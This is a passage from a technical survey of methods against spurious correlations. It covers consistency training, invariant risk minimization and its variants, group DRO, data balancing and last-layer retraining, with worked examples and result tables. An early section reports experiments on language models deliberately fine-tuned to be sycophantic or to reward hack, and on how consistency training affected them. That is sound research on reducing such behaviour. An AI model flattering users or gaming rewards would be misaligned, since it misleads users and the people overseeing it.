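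Because the mechanism remains, later training might restore its influence. After 125 steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions, all the trained models followed wrong cues more often. The original models did too, by a similar amount in most cases, so the increase may be a general effect of the fine-tuning.

### Why correct cues lose their influence

In all these objectives, the target depends only on the clean prompt. BCT's loss, for example, is lowest when the model gives each option the same probability with the cue as the starting model gave it without the cue. This holds whether the cue is right or wrong, so a model that used cues well would have a higher loss than one that ignored them. For Gemma, the cue was correct on 239 questions, and on 144 of these the clean answer differed from the cue, so BCT trained the model to reject the correct answer.

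A model should ignore the cue when the user guesses at random. Suppose a question has four options, and the user names the correct one with probability r and otherwise picks one of the other three at random. By Bayes' rule, the model should multiply its probability for the cued option by r, multiply each of the others by (1 − r)/3, and rescale all four to add up to 1. A cued option with a probability of 20% stays at 20% if r is 0.25, but rises to 75% if r is 0.8. In the training data, 20% of the cues were correct, so ignoring them was close to the best policy there.

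Gupta and colleagues tried drawing BCT's targets from this rule with r = 0.8. On Gemma, averaged over all positions, the rate of following wrong cues fell by 19 points, compared with 30 under ordinary BCT, and the rate of following correct cues fell by 28 points, compared with 38. The rule multiplies the odds of the cued option by twelve whether or not that option is correct, so it mostly makes the model follow all cues more often than it would after ordinary BCT.

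Another variant used the correct answers to choose the training targets. It kept the model's clean answer when that was right, replaced a wrong clean answer with the cued one when the cue was right, and dropped the remaining questions. The model still followed both kinds of cue less often, by 23 points for wrong cues and 24 for correct ones. The usual target does nothing to preserve the following of correct cues, but this better target was not enough to make the model ignore only the wrong ones. A 2B model may be unable to judge whether many of the cues are right.

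Reinforcement learning may work better. The paper cites a study that rewarded correct answers and made half the cues correct, and the models kept their performance when the cue was right. This approach needs an answer key, which consistency training was meant to avoid.

### Models that are already sycophantic

Consistency training also assumes that the model behaves well on clean prompts. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested models that did not. They fine-tuned open models to confirm users' correct answers to greatest-common-divisor problems, and the models then confirmed incorrect answers too. ACT raised the rate of sycophancy in these models by 18.8 points on average and lowered it in only 2 of 20 runs. BCT raised it by 10.0 points, though that increase could be due to chance. Africa and Mani's explanation is that the models' answers to clean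 prompts were often already sycophantic, so training reinforced the behaviour.

The same methods nearly always reduced reward hacking in models trained to reward hack, by 55.2 points for ACT and 48.5 for BCT. In a third experiment, models had learned to predict restaurant ratings partly from whether the review mentioned ambience. ACT increased errors of this kind by 9.5 points and BCT reduced them by 13.2, but neither change was statistically significant.

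The danger seems smaller for ordinary chat models. On average, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in base Llama models but hardly changed it in the instruction-tuned versions. In their jailbreak experiments, Irpan and colleagues kept only prompts whose clean version the model had refused. Filtering factual questions in a similar way would require knowing which clean answers are correct.

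### Consistency as a general objective

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for training language models on relations between answers in general. They propose a function that scores a set of prompts and answers together, giving 0 if the answers stand in the required relation and −1 if they don't. For sycophancy, two prompts that differ only in the user's stated preference should get answers with the same meaning. A sycophantic answer can look reasonable until one compares it with the answer another user would get. They also argue that checking whether two answers agree is easier than writing a good answer.

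They acknowledge that a model could meet such a requirement by giving everyone overcautious answers, and they recommend combining it with ordinary helpfulness training. They do not ask for perfect consistency, and they do not settle when consistency makes a model too rigid.

The argument is strongest where the added text should never matter. For instance, feedback on an essay should not become more favourable because the user says they like it. A suggested answer to a factual question can matter, because the user may have information the model lacks. The framework can describe this case, since it also covers changes to the prompt that should change the answer. But comparing the model's answers with each other isn't enough to check that it accepts correct suggestions and rejects wrong ones, because someone has to know which suggestions are correct.

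## Training across environments: invariant risk minimization and its successors

Consistency training needs someone to write out a change that should not affect the answer. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) only requires the supervisor to record which environment each example came from, such as a hospital, a country or a photographer. It then searches for a relation between features and label that holds in every environment.

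### The principle and the practical penalty

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, point out that researchers usually shuffle data from all sources together, which throws away the evidence about which relations are stable. Their first example has three variables, where x₁ causes y and y causes x₂. The value of y is x₁ plus noise of variance σ², and x₂ is y plus noise of variance 1. In one environment σ² is 10 and in the other it is 20, and x₁ itself also has variance σ². These are the coefficients of a least-squares regression that predicts y:

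| Features in the regression | Environment with σ² = 10 | Environment with σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ alone | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ alone | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

Only the regression on x₁ alone is the same in both environments. A regression on the pooled data would rely almost entirely on x₂, which predicts y more accurately, and it would fail wherever y produced x₂ differently. Minimizing the loss in the worse environment doesn't help. Arjovsky and colleagues show that this amounts to minimizing a weighted average of the two losses, and any such average favours x₂.

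IRM splits the model into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w on top of it. With R_e as the average loss in environment e, the objective is to

minimize Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to the constraint that, in every training environment, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower loss than w. If Φ keeps x₂ in the example, the best classifier differs between the environments, so no single w meets the constraint. If Φ keeps only x₁, a coefficient of 1 is best in both. An empty representation also meets the constraint, but it predicts badly, and the loss term rules it out.

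This problem has two levels, because checking the constraint for a single Φ means finding the best classifier in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace it with a penalty, in a version called IRMv1:

minimize Σ_e [R_e(Φ) + λ (∂R_e(w·Φ)/∂w)²] over Φ, with the derivative taken at w = 1.

Here Φ outputs the logit, and w is a single number that multiplies it. If the derivative is not zero, the model could lower its loss in that environment by becoming either more or less confident in all its predictions there. The penalty therefore measures whether the model's confidence is right in each environment separately, and λ sets the penalty's weight relative to the loss.

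### Colored MNIST as two binary features

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on Colored MNIST, which they built from pictures of handwritten digits. The label indicates whether the digit is below 5, but they flipped it in 25% of cases, so the digit's shape, the intended feature, agrees with the label 75% of the time. They then coloured each digit red or green. Colour, the spurious feature, agrees with the label 90% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

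We can calculate the penalty by hand if we treat shape and colour as two binary features. In the pooled data, colour agrees with the label 85% of the time, so the best colour-only predictor has logits of ±ln(0.85/0.15), or ±1.73. In an environment where colour agrees with a share p of the labels, the derivative is 1.73 × (0.85 − p). This is −0.087 where p = 0.9, because the predictor is not confident enough there, and +0.087 where p = 0.8, because it is too confident. The squared derivative is 0.0075 in both environments.

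The table compares this predictor with three others. The third uses the best logits for the pooled data when both features are available, and the fourth uses a logit of 1.35 for shape and 0.5 for colour.

| Predictor | Average training loss | Average penalty | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 0.423 | 0.0075 | 85% | 10% |
| Shape only | 0.562 | 0 | 75% | 75% |
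| Both, best for pooled data | 0.354 | 0.0033 | 85% | 10% |
| Both, mostly shape | 0.464 | 0.00016 | 75% | 75% |

Shape alone beats colour alone when λ is greater than (0.562 − 0.423)/0.0075, or about 19. It beats the best pooled predictor only when λ is above about 62, and the mostly-shape predictor only when λ is more than 600. The mostly-shape predictor always predicts the label that shape indicates, so a moderate λ can restore accuracy in the test environment while the model still uses colour to set its confidence.

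With a real network, ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment, while IRMv1 reached 70.8% and 66.9%. A network that saw only grey digits reached 73.0% in the test environment, so IRMv1 recovered most of what was possible. However, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, note that the IRMv1 result comes from the settings with the highest minimum accuracy across all three environments, including the test one. Someone who doesn't know how colour will behave at test time can't choose settings this way.

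### Too few environments

Spurious features whose relation to the label varies between environments can still form a combination whose relation doesn't. For example, water and blue light in the background might both indicate a waterbird. In one photographer's pictures their average strengths are 2 and 1, and in another's they are 1 and 2, with the same amount of noise. Each property's relation to the label differs between the two collections, but their sum has a strength of 3 in both, so IRM would accept it as invariant. Adding a third photographer's pictures, with strengths of 2 and 2, would prevent this, because no weighted combination of the two properties has the same non-zero strength in all three collections.

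Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove a general version of this. In their model, each environment has its own average values for the spurious features, and the input is a linear mixture of intended and spurious features. If there are more training environments than spurious dimensions, the IRM solution uses only the intended features. Otherwise it relies on spurious features too, and some predictor that uses only spurious features has a lower training loss than the best invariant predictor. Arjovsky and colleagues had also proved a result for linear models that requires more environments as the size of the representation grows, though in their experiments two were often enough.

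More training environments help less when the features are a nonlinear function of the input. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that matches the best invariant predictor near the training environments and the ERM predictor elsewhere. High-dimensional data from one environment lie close together, so a flexible model can follow one rule near the training data and another everywhere else. The constructed predictor comes very close to the optimum of the penalized objective, but its accuracy is almost zero in a sufficiently different environment where the spurious relations have reversed. To rule it out, the training environments would have to roughly cover the range of environments where the model might be used.

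The proof shows that such a predictor exists, not that gradient descent finds it.

### The gap between IRMv1 and the principle

The full principle requires the model's output to mean the same thing in every environment. IRMv1 checks only one number per environment, and Kamath and colleagues found a case where a predictor that is not invariant passes this check. Their example again uses the two binary features, with labels of +1 and −1 and squared loss. Shape now agrees with the label 90% of the time, while colour agrees 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other.

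As λ grows, IRMv1 approaches a predictor that follows shape but uses colour to set its confidence. It outputs ±0.956 when shape and colour agree and ±0.294 when they don't. An output of 0.956 would be right only if the labels in such cases averaged 0.956. The table shows the averages that follow from the stated percentages, counting a label as positive if it matches the shape.

| Colour agrees with the label | Average label where the model outputs 0.956 | Average label where it outputs 0.294 |
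|---|---|---|
| 80% (training) | 0.946 | 0.385 |
| 75% (training) | 0.929 | 0.500 |
| 10% (test) | 0.000 | 0.976 |

The model is overconfident in one kind of case and underconfident in the other. IRMv1 adds the two errors, weighted by their frequency and the size of the output, and they cancel exactly for any level of agreement between colour and label. The penalty is therefore zero even in the test environment. Adding more training environments in which colour agrees with over 72% of the labels wouldn't change the result.

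This predictor has a loss of 0.38 in the test environment, compared with 0.28 for ERM and 0.18 for the full IRM principle. All three make the same decisions, so their losses differ because of their confidence, not their accuracy. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on the corresponding version of Colored MNIST, IRMv1 did about as badly as ERM, but not worse.

### Sampling noise and scale

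Making λ as large as possible, as the calculation for Colored MNIST might suggest, can fail because in finite data even the intended feature varies a little between environments. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which shape agrees with exactly 75% of the labels and changed the rates to 75.5%, 74.5% and 74.9%, with similar small changes for colour. Under a strict constraint, the only remaining solution was to output zero for every input. A useful λ must therefore be large enough to suppress colour but small enough to tolerate sampling noise. They knew of no principled way to choose it.

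The penalty also depends on the scale of the model's outputs. If training could adjust both w and Φ, it could shrink Φ and enlarge w to match. Every prediction would stay the same, but the penalty Arjovsky and colleagues first considered could fall to zero. They fixed w at 1 to prevent this.

Even with w fixed, the penalty can also nearly vanish when logits are large. For an example classified correctly with margin m, the derivative of the logistic loss with respect to w has magnitude m/(1 + eᵐ), which is 0.27 at a margin of 1, 0.033 at 5 and 0.0005 at 10. A network that fits every training label with large margins therefore has almost no penalty in any environment, whatever features it uses. ResNet-50 fitted the whole Waterbirds training set, so IRMv1 would have little to correct there unless regularization or early stopping kept the margins small.

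### When the theory favours IRM

Despite these failures, IRM can still be better than ERM in some cases. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, compared how much data each method needs and found that the result depends on how the environments differ.

If only the mix of inputs changes and the relation between the whole input and the label stays the same, ERM and IRM converge on the same predictor and need similar amounts of data. If instead a hidden common cause links the spurious feature to the label, or the label causes the spurious feature, ERM keeps using that feature even with unlimited data in the linear and polynomial models studied. In the same models, IRM can get within a distance proportional to √ε of the desired predictor with a number of samples proportional to 1/ε². By that bound, halving the distance takes sixteen times as much data.

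Ahuja and colleagues also built three new versions of Colored MNIST. IRM did much better than ERM on the original, on a version where a hidden common cause linked colour and label, and on a version that combined this mechanism with the original's. Neither method had a clear advantage on the third new version, where the way examples were selected created the spurious relation without changing the relation between the whole image and the label.

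The theorem still requires many environments. For a polynomial model of degree p in n variables, the required number grows like nᵖ, so a quadratic model with ten variables would need on the order of a hundred. The theorem is therefore consistent with what Rosenfeld and colleagues found for linear models. IRM can beat ERM when there are enough environments, and their nonlinear result covers more flexible models than these polynomials.

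### What the successors change

Most later methods keep the idea of comparing environments and change what they compare or how they train.

Risk extrapolation (REx), proposed by Krueger and colleagues in 2020, penalizes the variance of the losses across environments. The colour-only predictor has losses of 0.336 and 0.509, so their variance is 0.0075, which happens to equal the IRMv1 penalty. The two methods can select different features when some environments are noisier than others. In the example with x₁ and x₂, predicting y from x₁ gives a mean squared error of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Using x₂ itself as the prediction gives an error of 1 in both. REx therefore selects x₂, the wrong feature, while x₁ satisfies IRM's constraint because that constraint allows the amount of noise to vary.

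*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) trains one classifier per environment and averages their predictions. Training updates each classifier in turn to lower the loss of the averaged prediction in that classifier's environment. When no such update can lower a loss, the average is the best classifier in every environment, which is IRM's constraint. This avoids the two-level problem, but the sum of water and blue light would still count as invariant.

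The information-bottleneck version of IRM adds a preference for representations that carry less information. It addresses cases where the intended feature determines the label completely, as the bird does in Waterbirds. A classifier with the logit b + 0.3s, where b is the bird and s is the background, labels every training photograph correctly. If training scales its logits up, its loss and IRMv1 penalty both approach zero, even though the background still has some weight. The quantity b + 0.3s takes four values and b alone takes two, so a preference for less information favours b. The same preference can favour a spurious feature when that feature is simpler than the intended one.

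Bayesian IRM is designed for large networks that overfit. It replaces the single estimate of the classifier on top of the representation with a probability distribution, to make it harder for a network to reduce the penalty by memorizing a limited sample.

Rosenfeld and colleagues show that their negative results extend to REx and several similar objectives, so changing the penalty doesn't make up for information missing from the environments.

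### What invariance identifies

More than one set of features can pass a test of invariance, even when the data and the test are perfect. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (Patel, 2026) works out which sets pass. It calls a set of measured variables invariant if the distribution of the label given those variables is the same in all environments. To compare whole distributions without assuming a formula for them, it represents each one as an operator between reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces, which are spaces of functions defined by a measure of similarity between data points. With a suitable choice of that measure, two operators are equal only if the distributions are equal.

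The result assumes that no environment changes how the label arises from its direct causes. Under two further conditions, the invariant sets are exactly those that contain all the direct causes and nothing the label affects, directly or indirectly. The direct causes are the smallest such set, but adding an irrelevant variable, or one that precedes the label, gives another invariant set.

The two conditions require the environments to vary both the causes of the label and its effects. The earlier chain from x₁ to y to x₂ shows why, if the noise in y is now the same in every environment. If no environment changes how y produces x₂, then x₁ and x₂ together pass the test, even though x₂ is an effect. If the distribution of x₁ also stays the same, the empty set passes too.

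Kamath and colleagues show why a method's choice of invariant set matters. In one of their examples, two features each have an invariant relation to the label. Predicting from the first gives a loss of 0.47 in every environment, and predicting from the second gives a loss of 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ varies between environments. If θ is negative in all the training environments, IRM selects the second feature, which has a higher loss than the first wherever θ is positive.

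Testing for invariance is also hard in practice. Patel tried two natural test designs that should wrongly reject an invariant set 5% of the time, but one did so 49% of the time and the other every time. The design he finally chose still rejected invariant sets too often. His analysis also concerns variables that are already measured, whereas IRM has to learn its features from pixels or text.

### A test on text classifiers

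The most favourable recent evidence for IRM comes from Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*. They froze DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, and trained only a linear classifier on its 768 output features, so ERM and IRMv1 had the same features and the same weights to adjust.

They used three datasets and created a spurious relation in each by three mechanisms:

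1. The label determines an inserted word. For example, "moon" or "sun" appears before common words such as "the" and "of" throughout a review. The word matches the label in 70% of examples in one training environment and 90% in the other.
2. A hidden common cause influences both the label and the inserted word. The word misreports this cause 1% of the time in one environment and 10% in the other.
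3. Selection keeps mostly examples in which the label matches some existing property, such as the star rating of a review or the length of an article. The share of matching examples is 70% or 90%.

The test data reverse the relation completely. The table shows test accuracy in percent, first for ERM and then for IRM.

| Source of the spurious relation | Amazon, is the review helpful | AG News, topic of the article | IMDb, thriller or romance |
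|---|---|---|---|
| Word determined by the label | 11.7 → 67.2 | 41.7 → 79.8 | 14.7 → 72.8 |
| Hidden common cause | 50.1 → 63.8 | 24.4 → 69.9 | 62.2 → 69.1 |
| Selection of examples | 54.4 → 72.1 | 75.6 → 83.6 | 20.9 → 70.1 |

IRM did better in all nine settings on data that differed from the training data, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. It did worse in all nine on data like the training data, by 2.2 to 11.7 points, because it did not use a feature that was still useful there.

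The design avoids several of the problems above. It has only one deliberate spurious feature for two environments, and a linear classifier on frozen features can't memorize the training set as a large network can. For the first mechanism, the researchers also flipped 20% of the training labels, which makes the text a less reliable predictor of the label. Label noise affects the results a good deal. In their search over settings, IRM with λ = 100 reached 80.5% on AG News when 25% of the labels were wrong, compared with 30.9% for ERM. With no wrong labels, ERM reached 80.7% and IRM 73.3%.

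That search raises two other doubts. Grunenwald and colleagues chose λ by its accuracy on OOD data, which gives IRM an advantage it wouldn't have in use. Also, in the search results for the hidden common cause, ERM beat IRM at every λ, on every dataset and at every level of label noise. This contradicts their statement that IRM was consistently better, as well as the middle row of the table above. They don't explain the difference, so the evidence for that mechanism is weak.

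### Gender and actors' names

Two further experiments used spurious features that language models already represent to some degree. Bias in Bios is a collection of about 400,000 short biographies, each labeled with a profession and a binary gender. Grunenwald and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish a profession with mostly male biographies from one with mostly female biographies. They resampled the data so that gender matched the typical one for the profession in 99% of cases in one training environment, 80% in the other, and none in the test data. They also flipped a quarter of the training labels, because the text otherwise reveals the profession so clearly that gender adds little.

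Over ten pairs of professions, average test accuracy rose from 43.35% with ERM to 78.78% with IRM, and IRM did better on every pair. The gain was larger for the five pairs with the most similar biographies (43.9 points) than for the five with the least similar (26.9 points). Accuracy rose from 35.0% to 83.6% for physicians and nurses, and from 8.4% to 47.1%, still below chance, for attorneys and paralegals, the most similar pair.

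In the other experiment, the researchers inserted actors' names into only 5% of film reviews. "Morgan Freeman" was added to positive reviews and "Adam Sandler" to negative ones, always in one environment and 85% of the time in the other. The researchers then measured how much accuracy fell when a test review contained the misleading name instead of no inserted name.

| Training | Overall test accuracy | Drop on negative reviews | Drop on positive reviews |
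|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.9 | 22.1 | 15.1 |
| IRM, λ = 10 | 74.5 | 17.9 | 11.4 |
| IRM, λ = 50 | 73.2 | 13.4 | 3.1 |
| IRM, λ = 100 | 70.4 | 14.8 | −5.1 |

A small λ slightly improved accuracy but left most of the classifier's reliance on names in place. With λ at 100, the average drop was only 4.9 points, but negative reviews still lost 14.8 points, while positive reviews became easier to classify when they contained the name associated with negative ones. The classifier had learned to treat that name as a sign of a positive review instead of ignoring it. This is probably because the two names have different associations from pretraining, so one penalty weight doesn't suit both. The problem is visible only when each class is checked separately, as the researchers did.

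### Natural and constructed environments

Every experiment by Grunenwald and colleagues used environments built to differ in the strength of a chosen spurious feature. Results are much less encouraging with environments that already exist in the data. Grunenwald and colleagues describe a study of natural language inference by Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021), who used the genres of the MNLI dataset as environments and found limited benefits from IRM. IRM did better when they constructed environments that differed in how common a known bias was. Broader comparisons on benchmarks such as DomainBed and WILDS have also found no consistent advantage over ERM.

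A plausible explanation for the MNLI result is that the dataset's genres differ in vocabulary and subject but have similar shortcuts. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for all genres, and if they tended to write "not" into contradictions in every genre, negation would look as invariant as the intended features.

To resample biographies by gender, researchers must already have identified gender as the spurious feature and labelled it in every training example. They could also use those labels to balance the data directly, which limits what the good results show. IRM would be most useful when researchers know only where the examples came from, but the evidence for it is weakest in that case. Methods that infer environments from the data don't require source information, but they depend on their own assumptions.

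### Building environments

Anyone building environments should make the spurious relation differ as much as possible between them. In the colour-only calculation, the penalty is proportional to the square of the gap between the environments' rates of agreement between colour and label. Those rates were 90% and 80%, a gap of 10 points, and shape alone won when λ was above 19. With the same average and a gap of 5 points, λ would have to exceed 74, and with a gap of 2 points, about 460. In the text experiments, too, IRM's OOD accuracy tended to rise with the gap. Randomly splitting one dataset is useless because both halves follow the same distribution.

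The gap also has to be large relative to sampling noise. If a feature agrees with 75% of the labels, the standard error of its measured agreement is 4.3 points with 100 examples per environment, almost as large as the 5 points by which colour's agreement differs from its average in each environment. With 10,000 examples, the standard error falls to 0.43 points.

The relation between the intended feature and the label has to stay the same across environments, and a careless split can change it. Suppose we divide Colored MNIST by whether shape and colour agree. Shape then matches the label 94% of the time in one part and 35% in the other, so IRM would reject shape, the feature it should keep. Arjovsky and colleagues warn against splitting on arbitrary variables for this reason. It's safer to split by something fixed before anyone assigned the labels, such as the place or date of collection,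 though even these can affect how people label.

Class proportions should also match across environments when the label causes the input. Suppose a bird's shape points to the right class 75% of the time for both waterbirds and landbirds. If half the birds are waterbirds, 75% of those that look like waterbirds are waterbirds. If only a fifth are waterbirds, the figure drops to 43%, even though the birds within each class look the same as before. IRM would treat this relation as unstable. Grunenwald and colleagues kept the classes balanced in all environments, so their success with film genres doesn't extend to data where the balance shifts.

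When there are several spurious features, training needs several environments in which their strengths vary separately. If water and blue light always become stronger together, even many environments can't show that they are separate features, though they can still show that both are unstable. The environments should also overlap in the kinds of input they contain, because otherwise a flexible model can learn to behave differently in each. Whether the training environments are sufficient also depends on how conditions vary outside the training range. Kamath and colleagues prove that if the data distribution is an analytic (very smooth) function of some underlying quantity, almost any two environments are enough to identify the predictors that the full IRM principle would accept in every environment. If the function is merely continuous, even infinitely many environments from one part of the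 range may not be enough.

A simple check on existing environments is to train an ordinary classifier on each one and compare its loss on new data from that environment with its loss on data from the others. If the classifiers make the same predictions with the same confidence, the environments don't differ in a way that IRM can use. If the classifiers disagree, someone still has to look at examples where they do, because the unstable relation may involve the intended feature.

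## Group distributionally robust optimization with known groups

The biography resampling experiment used gender labels only to build environments. Group DRO uses such labels directly to minimize the loss of whichever group currently does worst.

### The objective and the algorithm

Sagawa and colleagues assume that the data a model meets in use will be a mixture of the training groups in unknown proportions. The loss on a mixture can't exceed the loss on its worst group, so preparing for every mixture comes down to

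minimize max_g L_g(θ) over θ,

where L_g(θ) is the average loss on group g of a model with parameters θ. The model doesn't receive the group as an input, so it can label new examples whose group nobody knows.

The algorithm gives each group a weight q_g, equal at first, and repeats three steps:

1. Draw a group g at random, with equal chances for all groups, and then an example from it.
2. Multiply q_g by exp(η_q ℓ), where ℓ is the loss on that example and η_q is a step size. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
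3. Take a gradient step on the example, multiplied by q_g.

In Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm, a group whose loss stays high gains weight exponentially. An earlier algorithm picked the group with the worst average loss at each iteration, and they found this unstable in some settings. Their algorithm takes about as long as ordinary training.

The toy Waterbirds classifier shows how the group weights work. Suppose it has a weight of 0.5 on the bird, whose input is ±1, and a weight of 1 on the background, whose input is ±2. The correct class then has a logit of 2.5 when bird and background match and −1.5 when they don't. To keep the arithmetic short, each update below uses all four groups at once, with η_q = 1 and a learning rate of 0.5.

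| | Start | After update 1 | After update 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| q for each matched group | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| q for each mismatched group | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Classifier's weight on the bird | 0.50 | 0.85 | 1.06 |
| Classifier's weight on the background | 1.00 | 0.33 | −0.05 |
| Loss in matched groups | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Loss in mismatched groups | 1.70 | 0.60 | 0.27 |

In the first update, the mismatched groups' weights grow by a factor of e^1.70, or about 5.5, and the matched groups' weights grow by a factor of 1.08. After rescaling, the mismatched groups hold 84% of the total weight, so the gradient step mostly reduces the classifier's reliance on the background. An ordinary training step from the same starting point would have raised the classifier's weight on the background to 1.03, because 95% of the photographs have matching backgrounds. After the second update, the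 matched groups have the higher loss, so their weights would start to recover.

### When the network fits every training example

If a network classifies all its training examples correctly and with high confidence, the loss is close to zero in every group. The average loss and the largest group loss are then both close to zero, so the network is nearly optimal for both ERM and group DRO. Training also almost stops, because the group weights are multiplied by factors close to exp(0) = 1 and the gradients are close to zero.

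Sagawa and colleagues tested two ways to prevent this. One was a stronger penalty on squared weights, 10,000 times the usual strength for Waterbirds and 1,000 times for CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. The other was to stop training early, after one epoch (one pass through the data) instead of 300 for Waterbirds, one instead of 50 for CelebA, and 3 instead of 20 for MultiNLI, the inference dataset called MNLI above. The CelebA task is to recognize blond hair, with gender as the spurious feature, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. The MultiNLI groups are defined by the label and by whether the hypothesis contains a negation. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

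| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, standard | 60.0 | 41.1 | 65.7 |
| Group DRO, standard | 76.9 | 41.1 | 66.4 |
| ERM, strong penalty | 21.3 | 37.8 | – |
| Group DRO, strong penalty | 84.6 | 86.7 | – |
| ERM, early stopping | 6.7 | 25.0 | 66.0 |
| Group DRO, early stopping | 86.0 | 88.3 | 77.7 |

Regularization lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy on the image datasets. When a network can't fit every training example, training with ERM concentrates the errors on rare examples because they add little to the average loss. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, worst-group training accuracy was 35.7% for ERM and 97.5% for group DRO. With early stopping, group DRO's average test accuracy was at most 3 points below ERM's.

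Standard group DRO's worst-group accuracy of 76.9% on Waterbirds is an exception to the argument. Sagawa and colleagues describe the two unregularized methods as performing similarly, but this result is 17 points above ERM. Two networks that fit the training set can still differ on new photographs, and group DRO gave more weight to the rare groups during training. That weighting made no difference on CelebA.

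Even a regularized network overfits small groups more than large ones. In the Waterbirds model with the strong penalty, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test data than on training data for the smallest group, and 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of examples in the group. With C = 2, the value that worked best on Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training gives more weight to the small group. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell by 2.9 points. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 86.7% to 87.8%.

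### Balancing the data

A simpler alternative to group DRO is to fix the group weights in advance. For a convex loss, some fixed weighting gives the same solution as group DRO, but finding it is as hard as solving the original problem. For a neural network, such a weighting may not exist. The usual choice is to weight each group by the inverse of its size. In the comparison by Sagawa and colleagues, this weighting came within 6 points of group DRO on the image datasets but reached only 64.8% on MultiNLI, compared with 77.7% for group DRO.

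In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared two ways of balancing groups. Reweighting draws examples so that each group appears equally often in training. Subsampling cuts every group to the size of the smallest before training starts, which for Waterbirds leaves 224 of 4,795 photographs. They also used CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled toxic or not, in which mentions of a gender, race or religion are the spurious feature.

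| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 |
| Reweighted groups | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 |
| Subsampled groups | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 |

ERM does far better here than in the earlier experiments, probably because Idrissi and colleagues searched a wider range of settings for the best worst-group accuracy. Averaged over all four datasets, group DRO is 1.7 points ahead of subsampling. Without MultiNLI, subsampling leads by about a point, and it took 5 minutes per epoch instead of 39.

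Subsampling also depends much less on regularization. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only models with weak weight penalties and no early stopping, average worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points for reweighting, 10.3 for group DRO and 1.5 for subsampling. The theory of logistic regression suggests why. On separable data without regularization, training approaches the max-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest examples. Reweighting the examples doesn't change this classifier, but removing some of them can. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that, for a max-margin classifier, discarding data to balance the training set can lower worst-group error when the data have heavy tails, meaning extreme values are fairly common.

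On MultiNLI, only 7% of hypotheses contain one of the listed negation words, so a model needs other features for most examples. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that subsampling to equal group sizes discards too much data for such a mild shortcut, since it leaves 9,126 of 206,175 examples. The loss of data can't be the whole explanation, because subsampling keeps an even smaller share of CelebA and works well there. Recognizing hair colour probably takes fewer examples than judging whether one sentence follows from another.

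### Retraining only the last layer

These methods all train the whole network on adjusted data. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) asked whether that is necessary in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They trained ResNet-50 on versions of Waterbirds and tested it on ordinary photographs and on the same birds against a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

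| Training photographs | Ordinary test photographs | Grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

The network trained without any mismatched backgrounds recognized birds on grey almost as well as one trained only on pictures of birds on grey. It had learned the features needed to tell the birds apart, but its output depended too much on the background when there was one.

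Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), changes only how the network combines its features. It trains the network by ERM without group labels. Then it discards the last layer, which turns the features into logits, and fits a new one by logistic regression on a small held-out set with the same number of examples from each group. Kirichenko and colleagues repeat this fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights. They also penalize the absolute size of the weights, which removes many features.

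| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
| DFR | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

DFR roughly matches group DRO except on MultiNLI, and it needs group labels only for the held-out set. The comparison slightly favours DFR, which trains on held-out data that group DRO uses only to choose settings. For Waterbirds, those data also include an unusually high share of rare examples. Half of each kind of bird appears on each background, so they include more than twice as many waterbirds on land as the 56 in the training set. Retraining the last layer on the original training data works less well, perhaps because the network has already memorized the exceptions in those data.

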